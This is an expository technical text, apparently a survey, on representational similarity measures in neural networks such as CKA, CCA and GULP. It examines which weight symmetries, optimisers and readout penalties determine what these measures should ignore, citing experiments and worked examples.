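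Karasan tested five small open language models: three Qwen models, SmolLM2-1.7B and Pythia-1B. He applied five random rotations to each model's residual stream, adjusted the neighbouring weights to absorb them, and confirmed that the outputs stayed the same. With three question-answering datasets, this gave 75 comparisons of 100 passages each. He kept the thresholds calibrated on the original models. In the median comparison, the component count changed for 79 per cent of passages and the decision for 26 per cent. Repeating the analysis with new random shuffles and no rotation changed none of 1,200 decisions.

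The method also divides each unit by its standard deviation, which also depends on the axes. A control experiment therefore only centred the columns, so that rotation left the observed variances of the components exactly unchanged. The count still changed for 1,141 of 1,200 passages, so the change came from the shuffled reference. Karasan proves that no reference built from the activations alone can preserve each unit's distribution, rotate along with the data and also remove the correlations.

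The 26 per cent figure is probably partly due to the weakness of the score. Its area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was about 0.70. Many passages therefore presumably lay near the threshold, where a small shift changes the decision. Two alternative scores based on inner products did about as well, at 0.70 and 0.71, and rotations changed them by less than one part in ten million, so meeting the condition did not reduce accuracy in this case.

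### CKA in a ReLU layer

The common use of CKA is hard to reconcile with the same condition. The only changes that CKA ignores and a ReLU layer can absorb are permutations, with or without isotropic scaling. CKA also ignores rotations that the layer can't absorb, and it is sensitive to changes of gain that the layer can absorb.

CKA violates the condition only by reacting to gains. Tripling the gain of the rhombus's second unit lowered CKA to 0.78, and CKA falls towards 0.11 as that gain grows without limit, although a ReLU network could compensate exactly for the change. CKA has a different fault in ignoring rotations, because it then treats some layers as identical even though no function-preserving symmetry connects them. It has neither fault in the residual stream of an RMSNorm transformer, so the same measure can meet the condition in one part of a network and fail it in another.

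*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* measured the effect in three pretrained image classifiers. Its author, Armenta, multiplied each unit's activation by a random factor between 0 and 2 and adjusted the rest of the network to keep the output the same. He then compared the last hidden layer's activations on 25,000 images before and after the change, and averaged the results over 50 random rescalings. A measure that ignores all such changes would return 1 every time.

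| Measure | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-121 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA, corrected for sampling bias | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| RSA | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Bures similarity | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

These losses are small compared with the differences between networks. The same version of CKA gave 0.36 to 0.54 for pairs of different architectures, and at most 0.06 for a trained network and an untrained one. A CKA of 0.9 between two ReLU layers might therefore fall short of 1 only because their units are scaled differently, but a value of 0.4 is harder to explain that way. A wider range of scaling factors would lower the scores further. CCA would return exactly 1, because per-unit scaling is an invertible linear map.

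Godfrey and colleagues built two measures for the ReLU group. One normalises every unit and then finds the best one-to-one matching of units. The other is a form of CKA that replaces the inner product of two activation vectors with the largest product of their matching coordinates, max(x₁y₁, …, x_dy_d). Reordering the units doesn't change this maximum, but a rotation generally does.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, applied invertible linear maps to the last hidden layer of two small networks and gave the linear classifier the inverse map, so predictions stayed the same. "Gauge" is a physics term for a choice of coordinates with no observable effect. The cosine similarity between pairs of inputs shifted by 0.133 on average in a network trained on handwritten digits, and by 0.050 in one trained on CIFAR-10. In both networks, each input's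 ten nearest neighbours before and after the change had a mean Jaccard overlap of 0.72 (shared neighbours divided by all neighbours on either list). For lists of ten, this means that about eight neighbours stayed and two changed, although Cain reads it as about 28 per cent changing.

Cain's experiments show that the classifier can compensate for invertible linear maps of the representations. They don't show that the earlier layers could have produced the new activations, so they don't establish Cain's conclusion that representations are defined only up to such maps.

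### Adding and duplicating units

All the symmetries so far keep the number of units fixed. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, also consider changes of width, in networks with one hidden layer. They call a unit's activations across all inputs a feature, which is one column of X. They prove that a broad class of symmetries acts on the activations in only three ways, or their inverses:

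- Addition: the layer gains units that have no net effect on the output, for example because their outgoing weights are zero.
- Duplication: a unit is replaced by several copies that share its outgoing weight.
- Scaling: a unit's activations are multiplied by a non-zero number, and its outgoing weights compensate.

These changes affect representational geometry through the sum over units XXᵀ = Σⱼ xⱼxⱼᵀ, where xⱼ is the j-th column of X. Adding a unit adds a term, while duplicating or scaling a unit changes the weight of an existing term. Nine copies of the rhombus's second unit change XXᵀ exactly as tripling its gain does, so they also lower CKA to 0.78. Duplication works for any activation function, so a GELU layer, which can't absorb a change of gain, can still acquire the stretched geometry if it has room for the copies.

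These changes do not form a group of the kind defined earlier, because adding a unit produces a table with p + 1 columns. Undoing a change is also a problem, because removing a unit is safe only if it has no effect on the output, and X doesn't contain the outgoing weights needed to check this. Theiss and colleagues therefore use an equivalence relation in which two networks are equivalent if a finite chain of function-preserving changes connects them, whatever their widths.

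### Two networks that solve XOR

XOR is a small classification task with four inputs, (±1, ±1), and a target of 1 when the two signs differ. Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 ReLU networks with two hidden units on it. Of these, 296 reached the target loss, and they fell into six types of solution. Three types use only the difference x₂ − x₁, and the other three use only the sum x₁ + x₂. The table gives the hidden activations of one network from each family, computed from Theiss and colleagues' formulas.

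| Input | Target | Difference network | Sum network |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 0 | (0, 1.41) | (0, 0) |
| (1, −1) | 1 | (0, 0) | (1.41, 0) |
| (−1, 1) | 1 | (1.41, 2.83) | (1.41, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 1.41) | (2.83, 1.41) |

Both networks output 0.71 for the inputs with target 1 and −0.71 for the others. They are still different functions, because at (0, 0) the difference network outputs −0.71 and the sum network outputs 0.71. Their geometries are almost unrelated. Linear CKA is 0.01, and the measure Theiss and colleagues use, the correlation between off-diagonal inner products, is −0.03.

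Now suppose we add a copy of the sum network's first hidden unit to the difference network, with its incoming weights tripled and its outgoing weight set to zero. The difference network still computes the same function on every input. But its CKA with the sum network, which computes a different function, rises from 0.01 to 0.97, and its CKA with its own earlier version is only 0.14.

Theiss and colleagues prove that networks computing the same function can have a wider range of similarity scores as width grows, up to limits that don't depend on the function. If the inputs are affinely independent, as is typical when there are fewer images than pixels, a wide enough ReLU network can compute any given function with a geometry that correlates almost perfectly, positively or negatively, with any chosen reference. They guarantee this only for large widths, with about half a million extra units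 for 1,000 inputs. The theorem shows that these extreme networks exist, but training may rarely find them.

The same construction shows that no useful measure based on activations alone can ignore, across all widths, every change that leaves the output the same. Suppose two networks use the same activation function and each has one hidden layer, with representation matrices X and Y. If each network gains a copy of the other's hidden units, with outgoing weights of zero, neither function changes, but the two hidden layers now contain the same units. A measure that ignored such additions would have to score every pair of these networks as a perfect match. CCA ignores scaling and duplication because they don't change the span of the columns, but its score still changes when a new unit enlarges that span.

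### How a minimum-norm rule restores a unique geometry

The result for nonlinear networks extends an earlier one for linear networks. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, described all the weights with which a two-layer linear network can fit a given dataset optimally. Most of these solutions leave the hidden geometry nearly unconstrained. In one example, the hidden activations of the training items trace the shape of an elephant while the outputs stay correct. The same hidden representation can also support different functions, because the output weights can change without changing the representation.

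Two sets of solutions each have a unique geometry, because the hidden activations within each set can differ only by a rotation, which leaves XXᵀ unchanged. One set minimizes the sum of squared weights, and the other minimizes the sum of squared hidden activations and squared output weights. These criteria generally give different geometries, so two networks that compute the same function can look dissimilar if they meet different criteria.

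A single ReLU unit shows why minimising the weights works. Its incoming weights, including the bias, have length w, and its outgoing weights have length a. Rescaling the unit changes w and a but keeps their product β fixed. The sum w² + a² is smallest when both lengths equal √β, so minimising it fixes the gain. If a unit has no effect on the output, its weights only add to the total, so minimisation sets them to zero. Copies of a unit share β, and their contributions to XXᵀ add up to that of the single unit. Each feature is therefore weighted in the geometry by its contribution to the output. Theiss and colleagues prove that this makes the geometry unique at every sufficient width under certain conditions, which all six XOR solutions meet.

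Braun and colleagues suggest why real networks might end up near such solutions. In their linear networks, random noise in the weights does the least damage, on average, to solutions that minimise hidden activations and output weights. Neither noise in the inputs nor error on new data determines a single geometry. Penalties on large weights, which are common in training, also favour low-norm solutions.

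Yamins and Nayebi (2026) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *Contravariance Theory* about networks with no spare capacity. If two networks match up to an affine map at two adjacent layers, every unit in the earlier layer whose nonlinearity the task uses must match a unit in the other network, up to scaling. The guaranteed fraction of matched units is the number the task requires divided by the width of the layer, so a layer twice as wide as necessary is guaranteed matches for only half its units. Relatedly, Theiss and colleagues argue that harder tasks need not leave less freedom if models grow along with task difficulty.

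### The case for measuring implementation

The main objection to this condition is that a representation reflects how a network computes its function. If a measure depended only on the function, comparing outputs would give the same information without examining the network's internals. Klabunde and colleagues treat functional and representational similarity as separate families for this kind of reason. The matrix that *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* proposes as an alternative to hidden activations illustrates the objection. For ReLU networks, it depends only on the function near each input, so anyone able to query the outputs there could in principle compute it.

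Networks with the same outputs can also behave differently once their weights change. Braun and colleagues rescaled or duplicated units in ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits, keeping the outputs the same. Adding noise to the weights then raised the test error faster than in the original networks. Rescaling also affects further training. If a unit's incoming weights double and its outgoing weights halve, the gradient on the outgoing weights doubles and the gradient on the incoming weights halves, so the next step of gradient descent generally leads to a different function than it would have without rescaling.

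Lehman and Stanley (2026) give a more striking case in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. They compared small image-generating networks that people had bred by repeatedly selecting pictures with networks trained by gradient descent to reproduce the same pictures. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) had found that the bred networks tend to encode a regularity such as symmetry once, while the trained ones encode it in separate pieces. Lehman and Stanley repeatedly fine-tuned both kinds to change part of the picture and then restore it, and measured how much the rest of the picture degraded. The bred networks forgot substantially less. This advantage depended on using variations that suited their internal organisation, and the networks are far from typical. Still, nobody could have told from the initial outputs which networks would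 forget more.

This evidence doesn't refute the argument, because the argument's first premise concerns only statistics that describe a function. Forgetting and sensitivity to weight noise depend on the particular weights, so a measure that ignored every function-preserving change could not predict them. But a verdict on whether a passage contains an answer shouldn't change when someone rewrites the weights without altering any output, so Karasan's condition applies to it in full.

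Comparisons of separately trained networks often fall between these cases, since "they learned the same solution" can be a claim about function or mechanism. Invariance to the symmetries of the given layer at its width is a reasonable starting point, and it doesn't make the measure redundant. Under RMSNorm, for example, a measure can ignore every rotation and still depend on all the distances between inputs. Whether a measure should ignore ReLU gains depends on training. If nothing in training constrains the gains, they are arbitrary and a measure of shared computation should ignore them. If training has driven the weights close to minimum norm, the gains reflect how much each feature contributes to the output, and ignoring them loses that information.

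## Should invertible linear maps count as leaving a representation unchanged?

A network can absorb every invertible linear map only in a few places, such as linear layers and the value vectors of attention heads, but CCA is invariant to these maps everywhere. The arguments for this invariance are that the next layer's weights can undo any such map and that, in some families of models, networks with equal outputs must have linearly related representations. The main arguments against it are that a linearly invariant measure can't distinguish layers that have as many units as there are inputs, and that stretching activations changes how the following layers train.

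### The layer as a subspace

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) treats each unit as a vector of its activations on all the inputs, and a layer as the subspace these vectors span. An invertible linear map mixes these vectors, which are the columns of X, but preserves their span, so the layer in this sense stays the same. The next layer can also compensate by applying the inverse map.

Raghu and colleagues tested how much of a layer's useful information a small subspace contains. They projected a 512-unit layer of a CIFAR-10 network onto the directions that SVCCA ranked highest when comparing it with a second network. With 25 directions, accuracy was nearly the same as with all 512 units. Matching that accuracy with a subset of individual units took many more than 25. The useful information lay in a few directions that didn't line up with single units. But the projection kept the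 relative scale of those directions, so the experiment doesn't show that scale is irrelevant.

### Equal outputs imply a linear relation

In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) prove that in a broad family of models, two networks with equal output probabilities must have linearly related activations in their last hidden layers. Each model in the family has an embedding f(x), which is the vector of M activations in the last hidden layer, and an unembedding g(y), a vector of the same length for each label y. The probability of a label is

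p(y | x) = exp(f(x)ᵀg(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)ᵀg(y′)),

where the sum runs over all labels y′. Most image classifiers have this form, and so do language models such as GPT-2, whose labels are the possible next tokens.

Suppose a second model, f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities. Take the ratio of the probabilities of two labels a and b. The denominators cancel, and the logarithm gives

(g(a) − g(b))ᵀf(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b))ᵀf′(x).

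Let L be the matrix whose columns are the differences g(a) − g(b) for M chosen pairs of labels, and let L′ be the matrix of corresponding differences for the second model. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x) for every x. If L and L′ are invertible, f(x) = Af′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ is the same for every input.

The theorem's diversity condition requires that some choice of M pairs makes both matrices invertible. If the set of labels is fixed, it must contain at least M + 1 labels. The smallest GPT-2 model easily meets this minimum, with 768 units in its last hidden layer and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A CIFAR-10 classifier with 512 units in that layer would need at least 513 classes, but it has ten. With ten classes, its outputs depend on at most nine directions of the embedding and do not constrain the others.

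In the theorem, A can be any invertible matrix, but the architecture may restrict it further. Suppose a language model applies RMSNorm just before the unembedding, and we fold the learned gains into the unembedding weights. All embeddings then have the same length. If they point in enough different directions, only an orthogonal matrix can map one model's embeddings to another's. If two such models have equal outputs, their last representations also have a perfect CKA score.

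Roeder and colleagues also looked for the linear relation in trained models, whose outputs are never exactly equal. In a simulation with 18 classes and two-dimensional embeddings, the mean CCA between two networks reached its maximum after about 4,000 training steps. For networks trained to match halves of CIFAR-10 images, it increased with the amount of data and with hidden width, from 64 to 8,192 units. They also ran SVCCA on four pretrained GPT-2 models of different sizes, using about 2,000 sentences. The last hidden layers were more strongly correlated across models than three earlier layers, in line with the theorem. The GPT-2 result supports the theorem only indirectly, because the theorem covers embeddings of equal dimension and these models differ in width.

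### When a layer has as many units as there are inputs

Kornblith and colleagues prove that if a similarity measure is invariant to invertible linear maps, it gives the same score to every full-rank representation with at least as many units as inputs.

Let X and Y be n-by-p tables of rank n, so p is at least n. The rows of X are linearly independent, so we can add p − n rows below them to make an invertible square matrix X⁺. We extend Y to Y⁺ in the same way and set A = (X⁺)⁻¹Y⁺. Then A is invertible and X⁺A = Y⁺. The first n rows of this equation are XA = Y. A measure s that is invariant to invertible linear maps therefore satisfies s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z) for any table Z.

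Centring the columns lowers the threshold by one. The last row is then minus the sum of the others, so we can drop it and apply the proof to the remaining n − 1 rows. With four inputs and three units, for example, the inputs' representations are the corners of a tetrahedron, and an affine map can turn any tetrahedron into any other.

The problem begins well before the width reaches this threshold. The mean squared canonical correlation between two centred tables of width p is ‖Q_YᵀQ_X‖²/p, where Q_X and Q_Y are orthonormal bases for their columns. This is the average squared length of the projections of Q_X's columns onto the span of Y. If the activations are independent Gaussian noise, each column of Q_X points in a random direction in the (n − 1)-dimensional space of centred vectors. Its squared length is 1, which on average divides equally among the n − 1 dimensions, so the part inside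 the p-dimensional span of Y has an expected value of

p / (n − 1).

Two unrelated layers of 500 units thus have an expected score of 0.5 on 1,001 inputs and 0.05 on 10,001 inputs. With 800 units and 1,001 inputs, the expected score is 0.8, and at least 600 of the 800 correlations equal exactly 1, because two 800-dimensional subspaces of a 1,000-dimensional space must share at least 600 dimensions.

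CKA also has a chance level above zero. For the same Gaussian noise, this level is roughly p/(n + p), or 0.33 with 500 units and 1,001 inputs. It is usually much lower in real networks, because the activations vary mostly along a few directions and CKA gives the others little weight. CCA whitens the activations first, so it weights all 500 directions equally.

Kornblith and colleagues tested several measures on ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network, each trained on CIFAR-10 from a different random starting point. They left out the output layer. For each of the other nine layers in one copy, they found the most similar of the nine in another copy and checked whether it was the corresponding layer. Linear CKA matched layers correctly 99.3 per cent of the time and linear regression 45.4 per cent. CCA did so 10.6 per cent of the time with mean squared correlations and 1.4 per cent with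 mean correlations. Random guessing would be correct about 11 per cent of the time.

Unequal widths may explain much of CCA's failure. The first layers have 16 channels at each of 32 × 32 image positions. If each channel at each position counts as a unit, these layers have 16,384 units, and the chance level is 0.33 even with all 50,000 training images. Later layers are narrower and have lower chance levels, so a wide layer can look like the best match just because it is wide.

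The same test on Transformers supports this explanation. All their layers have the same width, so none scores higher by chance because of its width. Kornblith and colleagues used 75,804 tokens. Depending on where in the layer they recorded the activations, CCA with mean squared correlations found the right layer 88 to 95 per cent of the time, and linear CKA found it 74 to 96 per cent of the time.

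### How stretching activations changes training

The second objection applies however many inputs there are. Suppose a layer with weights W receives activations xᵢ and computes zᵢ = Wxᵢ. Let δᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to zᵢ. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes W by −η Σᵢ δᵢxᵢᵀ, so the layer's output on input j changes by

−η Σᵢ δᵢ (xᵢᵀxⱼ).

The incoming activations affect this change only through z and their inner products with each other. A rotation preserves these inner products. If the starting weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, such as independent Gaussians of equal variance, rotating the activations does not change the probability of any training outcome. Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) prove this for any loss function and any architecture after the first layer in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make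 Information in the Dataset Unusable*.

Stretching a representation changes its inner products, and this affects how fast a linear regression learns from it. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the error along the i-th principal direction shrinks as exp(−λᵢt), where t is training time and λᵢ is the sum of squared activations along that direction. For the rhombus these sums are 18 and 2, so the error along the long diagonal shrinks at nine times the rate of the error along the short one. When the first has fallen to 1 per cent of its initial value, the second is still at 60 per cent. CCA ignores the threefold stretch that turns the rhombus into a square, but that stretch makes both errors shrink at the same rate.

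Whitening has a more drastic effect. If there are no more inputs than dimensions, whitening the training and test inputs together makes the inner product of any two different inputs zero. Wadia and colleagues prove that the trained model's predictions on the test inputs then contain no information about those inputs, so the model can't generalise. With far more inputs than dimensions, they expect the effect to be minimal. Cain treats whitening as one possible choice of coordinates for a representation. That is reasonable for a network whose later weights compensate for the choice, but the choice affects a layer that still has to be trained.

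By the training argument, then, two representations are the same if a new layer trained on either would learn the same things at the same rate. Even isotropic scaling doesn't strictly preserve a representation under this definition. Doubling all activations quadruples the inner products, so training stays the same only if we also reduce the learning rate and the starting weights.

### Other optimisers and normalisation layers

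The argument for rotations assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. A rotation mixes the weights and changes these estimates, so it affects training, while permutations and sign flips do not.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, tested this on the queries and keys of attention heads. He trained pairs of transformers that started with identical outputs but whose query and key coordinates differed by a rotation. The two models in each pair remained equivalent up to rounding error under gradient descent. Under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their query–key products differed by 56 per cent in relative norm.

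The effect can be large even for small rotations of the input data. DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (*How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, 2025) trained small ReLU networks on a two-dimensional classification problem whose best decision boundary is curved. Adam learned a curved boundary, while gradient descent learned a straight one. When they rotated the data by less than six degrees, Adam also learned a straight boundary, which was worse than gradient descent's. This problem is artificial, but Maes, Zhang and colleagues (*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, 2024) found that random rotations of the parameter space also make Adam worse at training transformers.

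Second-order optimisers, which use the curvature of the loss, strengthen the case for counting invertible linear maps as leaving a representation unchanged. For a linear model with squared loss, an exact second-order step replaces the inner product xᵢᵀxⱼ with xᵢᵀF⁻¹xⱼ, where F = Σₖ xₖxₖᵀ. If every x becomes Ax, where A is invertible, F becomes AFAᵀ and the new product is unchanged. Consistent with this, Wadia and colleagues find that pure second-order optimisation can harm generalisation in much the same way as whitening. The table lists the changes to incoming activations that do not affect training, assuming the starting weights have a matching symmetry.

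| Optimiser | Changes that do not affect training |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo | orthogonal transformations |
| Adam, RMSProp, Lion | permutations and sign flips |
| Exact second-order method, linear model | invertible linear transformations |

The training argument supports invariance to exactly the orthogonal transformations only for some optimisers. Under Adam, it supports invariance to a smaller group, and stretches still count as changing the representation.

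Normalisation layers also change which differences affect training. Batch normalisation removes the units' original gains, so it turns the rhombus into a square. If we rotate the rhombus by 45 degrees first, both units have equal variance, and standardising them leaves one diagonal three times as long as the other. Later training is then insensitive to per-unit scaling but sensitive to rotation, the reverse of training without normalisation. Raghu and colleagues found that batch normalisation layers are almost perfectly similar to the layers before them under SVCCA, which is appropriate if the gains are arbitrary. Kornblith and colleagues instead cite the popularity of batch normalisation as evidence that training is sensitive to scale. Both points are sound, because batch normalisation changes how the next layer trains by removing the original gains.

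### Nearly equal output distributions

Separately trained networks never have exactly equal outputs, so Roeder and colleagues' theorem is useful only if networks with nearly equal outputs have nearly linearly related representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two models' outputs does not guarantee this. This divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities. Standard training with the cross-entropy loss minimises the KL divergence between the data distribution and the model's distribution.

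The proof starts with a model whose embeddings form one cluster per label, each near that label's unembedding vector. A second model has the same clusters, but the labels are swapped among them. In general, no linear map takes one arrangement to the other. Lengthening all the unembedding vectors in both models makes each model give more of the probability to the correct label, so their outputs converge while the embeddings stay fixed. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, and mean CCA never rose above 0.001.

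The KL divergence barely reflects the difference because it gives little weight to unlikely labels. If one model gives a wrong label a probability of 10⁻⁴ and another gives it 10⁻⁸, the log-probabilities differ by 9.2, but this adds less than 0.001 to the divergence. The proof of the linear relation, however, uses the log-probabilities of unlikely labels as much as those of likely ones.

Nielsen and colleagues saw a similar exchange of clusters in CIFAR-10 classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings. In one network the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses. The networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean CCA between their embeddings was only 0.55. This shows that networks that perform about equally well can have embeddings that are far from linearly related. It is weaker evidence that this can happen when the networks' output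 distributions are nearly equal, because the KL divergence between these two was about 1.1.

They also construct a distance between output distributions that does guarantee similarity. For each label, it divides the log-probabilities by a measure of how much they vary across inputs, then takes the standard deviation of the difference between the two models' scaled values. It does the same with inputs and labels exchanged. The distance is the largest of these values, together with two lightly weighted terms that make it a proper metric. If this distance is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity that accounts for both embeddings and unembeddings is at most 2Mε.

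That dissimilarity never exceeds 1, so the guarantee is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M). For two-dimensional embeddings this limit is 0.25, but the two CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart. For 768 dimensions the limit falls to 0.00065. Results on synthetic data were more encouraging, with wider networks having both closer distributions and more similar representations.

### A bound based on logits

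*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* gives a simpler condition. The logits are the products f(x)ᵀg(y) before the softmax, shifted so that they sum to zero over the labels. The squared logit distance d² is the sum over labels of the squared differences between two models' logits, averaged over inputs. For embeddings of dimension m,

mean CCA ≥ 1 − d² / (mμ),

where μ is the variance of one model's logits along the weakest of the m directions in which they vary. If m is 10, μ is 0.2 and d² is 1, mean CCA is at least 0.5. If μ is 0.1 or less, the bound guarantees nothing.

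The KL divergence bounds the logit distance only if every label's probability is at least some fixed τ > 0. When τ is below 1/3, the squared logit distance is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million.

In the paper's experiments, student networks learn to imitate a teacher's outputs, some by minimising the KL divergence from the teacher and others by minimising the squared logit distance. SUB is a set of synthetic bird images.

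| Dataset | Label accuracy, KL student | Label accuracy, logit student | Mean CCA with teacher, KL student | Mean CCA with teacher, logit student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 7 classes | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.58 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| SUB, 33 classes | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.99 |

Students with almost the same accuracy thus differed greatly in how closely their embeddings matched the teacher's. On SUB, linear classifiers trained to recover attributes such as crest colour from the embeddings were right 72 per cent of the time for the logit students and 6 per cent for the KL students, where chance is 3 per cent.

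These results favour the logit distance as a training objective, but they don't isolate the weakness of the KL divergence that the theory describes. On the synthetic data and SUB, the logit students ended closer to the teacher than the KL students did, even in KL divergence. The KL students' embeddings may therefore have differed partly because training left their outputs further from the teacher's.

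The paper also shows that CCA is invariant to too many transformations even for models in this family. If a matrix A relates two models' embeddings, equal outputs require its inverse transpose to relate their shifted unembeddings. CCA compares embeddings and unembeddings separately, so both scores can be 1 even when the two linear maps don't satisfy this condition and the output distributions differ.

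### Which objections more inputs can answer

The constant-score theorem and the chance level both concern estimation from a limited number of inputs. With 500 units, using 100,001 inputs reduces the chance level to 0.005, and CCA's success on Transformers shows that it can identify layers when there is enough data and the widths are equal. The inputs don't need labels, so they need not be limited to the training set. When more inputs are unavailable, analysts can at least compare a CCA score with the chance level, p/(n − 1), before interpreting it.

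Regularisation also reduces the estimation problem, but the measure is then no longer invariant to invertible linear maps. Kornblith and colleagues consider a version of CCA that multiplies the contribution of each principal component by λ/(λ + κ), where λ is the component's sum of squared activations and κ is the strength of the penalty. When κ = 0, this is ordinary CCA. As κ grows, suitably normalised scores approach linear CKA. Any positive κ makes the score depend on the scale of the activations, so choosing κ means deciding how much scale should matter. Kornblith and colleagues therefore warn that regularisation makes the meaning of "similarity" more ambiguous.

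The training argument concerns meaning, and more data can't answer it. More data also can't answer another observation by Kornblith and colleagues, that attention and feed-forward sublayers in Transformers differ in the scale of their features, a pattern that recurs across networks trained from different starting points. CKA reveals this pattern, but CCA gives the same score before and after the operation that rescales each feature, however many tokens one uses. Kornblith and colleagues also argue that the directions of largest variance are useful and consistent across networks, a claim that depends on how much weight low-variance directions deserve.

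Identifiability supports linear invariance for a limited purpose. If the question is whether two models with enough labels define the same output distribution, a measure comparing their last hidden layers should ignore the linear maps that the unembeddings can undo. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* recommends linearly invariant measures only for this setting. The identifiability theorem does not cover earlier layers, where the case for linear invariance rests on the next layer's ability to compensate for such maps. That ability is a good reason to ignore stretches when asking what a linear layer could compute from the activations, but not what gradient descent would learn from them.

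## What does each choice say about what a readout can recover?

Researchers fit readouts to a layer's activations to test, for example, whether the layer contains the position of an object in an image. From this point of view, two representations are alike if readouts can recover the same quantities from both with the same ease, so choosing an invariance group means choosing what counts as easy to recover. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, start from the premise that anything a linear readout can recover from a layer is readily available to the layers after it.

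### How the penalty determines the group

A linear readout predicts a target z, with one number per input, as Xw, where w has one weight per unit. Applying an invertible linear map A to the activations, which turns X into XA, doesn't change what the readout can predict, because changing the weights from w to A⁻¹w gives the same predictions.

When an invertible linear map A transforms a representation, a linear readout with weights w can produce the same outputs by changing its weights. If large weights aren't penalized, the readout is therefore unaffected by every such map. A ridge readout penalizes the sum of its squared weights, and this penalty stays the same for every w only if A preserves lengths, so only orthogonal transformations leave a ridge readout unaffected.

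Some readouts instead have a penalty equal to the sum of the absolute values of their weights, which favours solutions that use few units. The weight vectors with a penalty of at most 1 form a solid whose corners each have a single weight of 1 or −1 and zeros elsewhere. A linear map that preserves the penalty must send corners to corners, so it can only reorder the units and flip their signs.

In the rhombus, reading out the target (1, 0, −1, 0) takes a weight of 0.33 on unit 1 and none on unit 2. After a rotation by 45 degrees, it takes two weights of size 0.24. The sum-of-squares penalty is still 0.11, but the absolute-value penalty rises from 0.33 to 0.47. Tripling the gain of unit 2 lowers both penalties for the target (0, 1, 0, −1), because the required weight falls from 1 to 0.33.

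An intercept in the readout absorbs any translation. Isotropic scaling changes the effect of a fixed ridge penalty, because doubling all activations halves the weights needed for the same output and so makes the penalty less severe. Analysts can remove this effect by normalising the activations or by choosing the penalty separately for each representation.

A prior on the weights can have the same effect as a penalty. *Bayesian Comparisons Between Representations* (2024) compares the predictions that linear readouts make when their weights have a zero-mean Gaussian prior. If the weights are independent and have equal variance, the covariance of the predictions Xw is proportional to XXᵀ. The comparison therefore depends only on the inner products between the inputs' representations, which rotations preserve.

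### The average agreement between two readouts

Harvey and colleagues turn this idea into a family of similarity measures. They choose the weights that maximise

(1/n) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀGw.

The first term measures the readout's agreement with the target, and the second penalises the readout for large outputs and weights. Here G = aC + bI, where C = XᵀX/n is the covariance matrix of the centred activations. The penalty wᵀGw equals (a/n)‖Xw‖² + b‖w‖², so a controls the penalty on outputs and b the penalty on weights. In a brain, these would correspond to the energy neurons use for firing and the resources they use for strong synapses. Setting a = 1 gives ordinary ridge regression with penalty b.

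Setting the gradient to zero gives w = (1/n)G⁻¹Xᵀz. The prediction is therefore K_X z, where

K_X = (1/n) X G⁻¹ Xᵀ.

This n-by-n matrix, the normalised kernel, turns any target into the best prediction of it from X. A second representation Y has its own kernel K_Y. For one target, the inner product of the two predictions is zᵀK_X K_Y z, which equals the trace of K_X K_Y zzᵀ. Now suppose that target values at different inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The average of zzᵀ is then the identity matrix, so

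average agreement = tr(K_X K_Y), and
average squared distance = ‖K_X − K_Y‖².

### Recovering CCA, CKA and GULP

To see how the kernel treats each principal direction, write X = USVᵀ. The variance along direction i is λᵢ = sᵢ²/n, and substituting this into the formula for K_X gives

K_X = U · diag(λᵢ / (aλᵢ + b)) · Uᵀ.

The readout splits the target into components along the columns of U and multiplies each one by λᵢ/(aλᵢ + b). It loses any part of the target outside the span of these columns. Different values of a and b give three known measures. *GULP* (Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) introduces a distance of the same name, designed for comparing ridge readouts.

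| Measure | a | b | Weight of a direction with variance λ | Linear maps ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 1 | 0 | 1 | all invertible |
| GULP | 1 | above 0 | λ/(λ + b) | orthogonal |
| Linear CKA | 0 | above 0 | λ/b | orthogonal, isotropic scaling |

For CCA, the kernel is the projection onto the span of the columns. The trace of the product of two such projections is the sum of the squared canonical correlations, and dividing by the width gives their mean. For CKA, the kernel is proportional to XXᵀ, and dividing the trace of the product of two such kernels by ‖K_X‖ ‖K_Y‖ gives the usual score. GULP is the distance ‖K_X − K_Y‖.

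The last column follows from the weights. If b is positive, λ/(aλ + b) increases strictly with λ, so we can recover XXᵀ from K_X, and hence X up to a rotation. If b is zero, every direction has the same weight, and we can recover only the span of X's columns.

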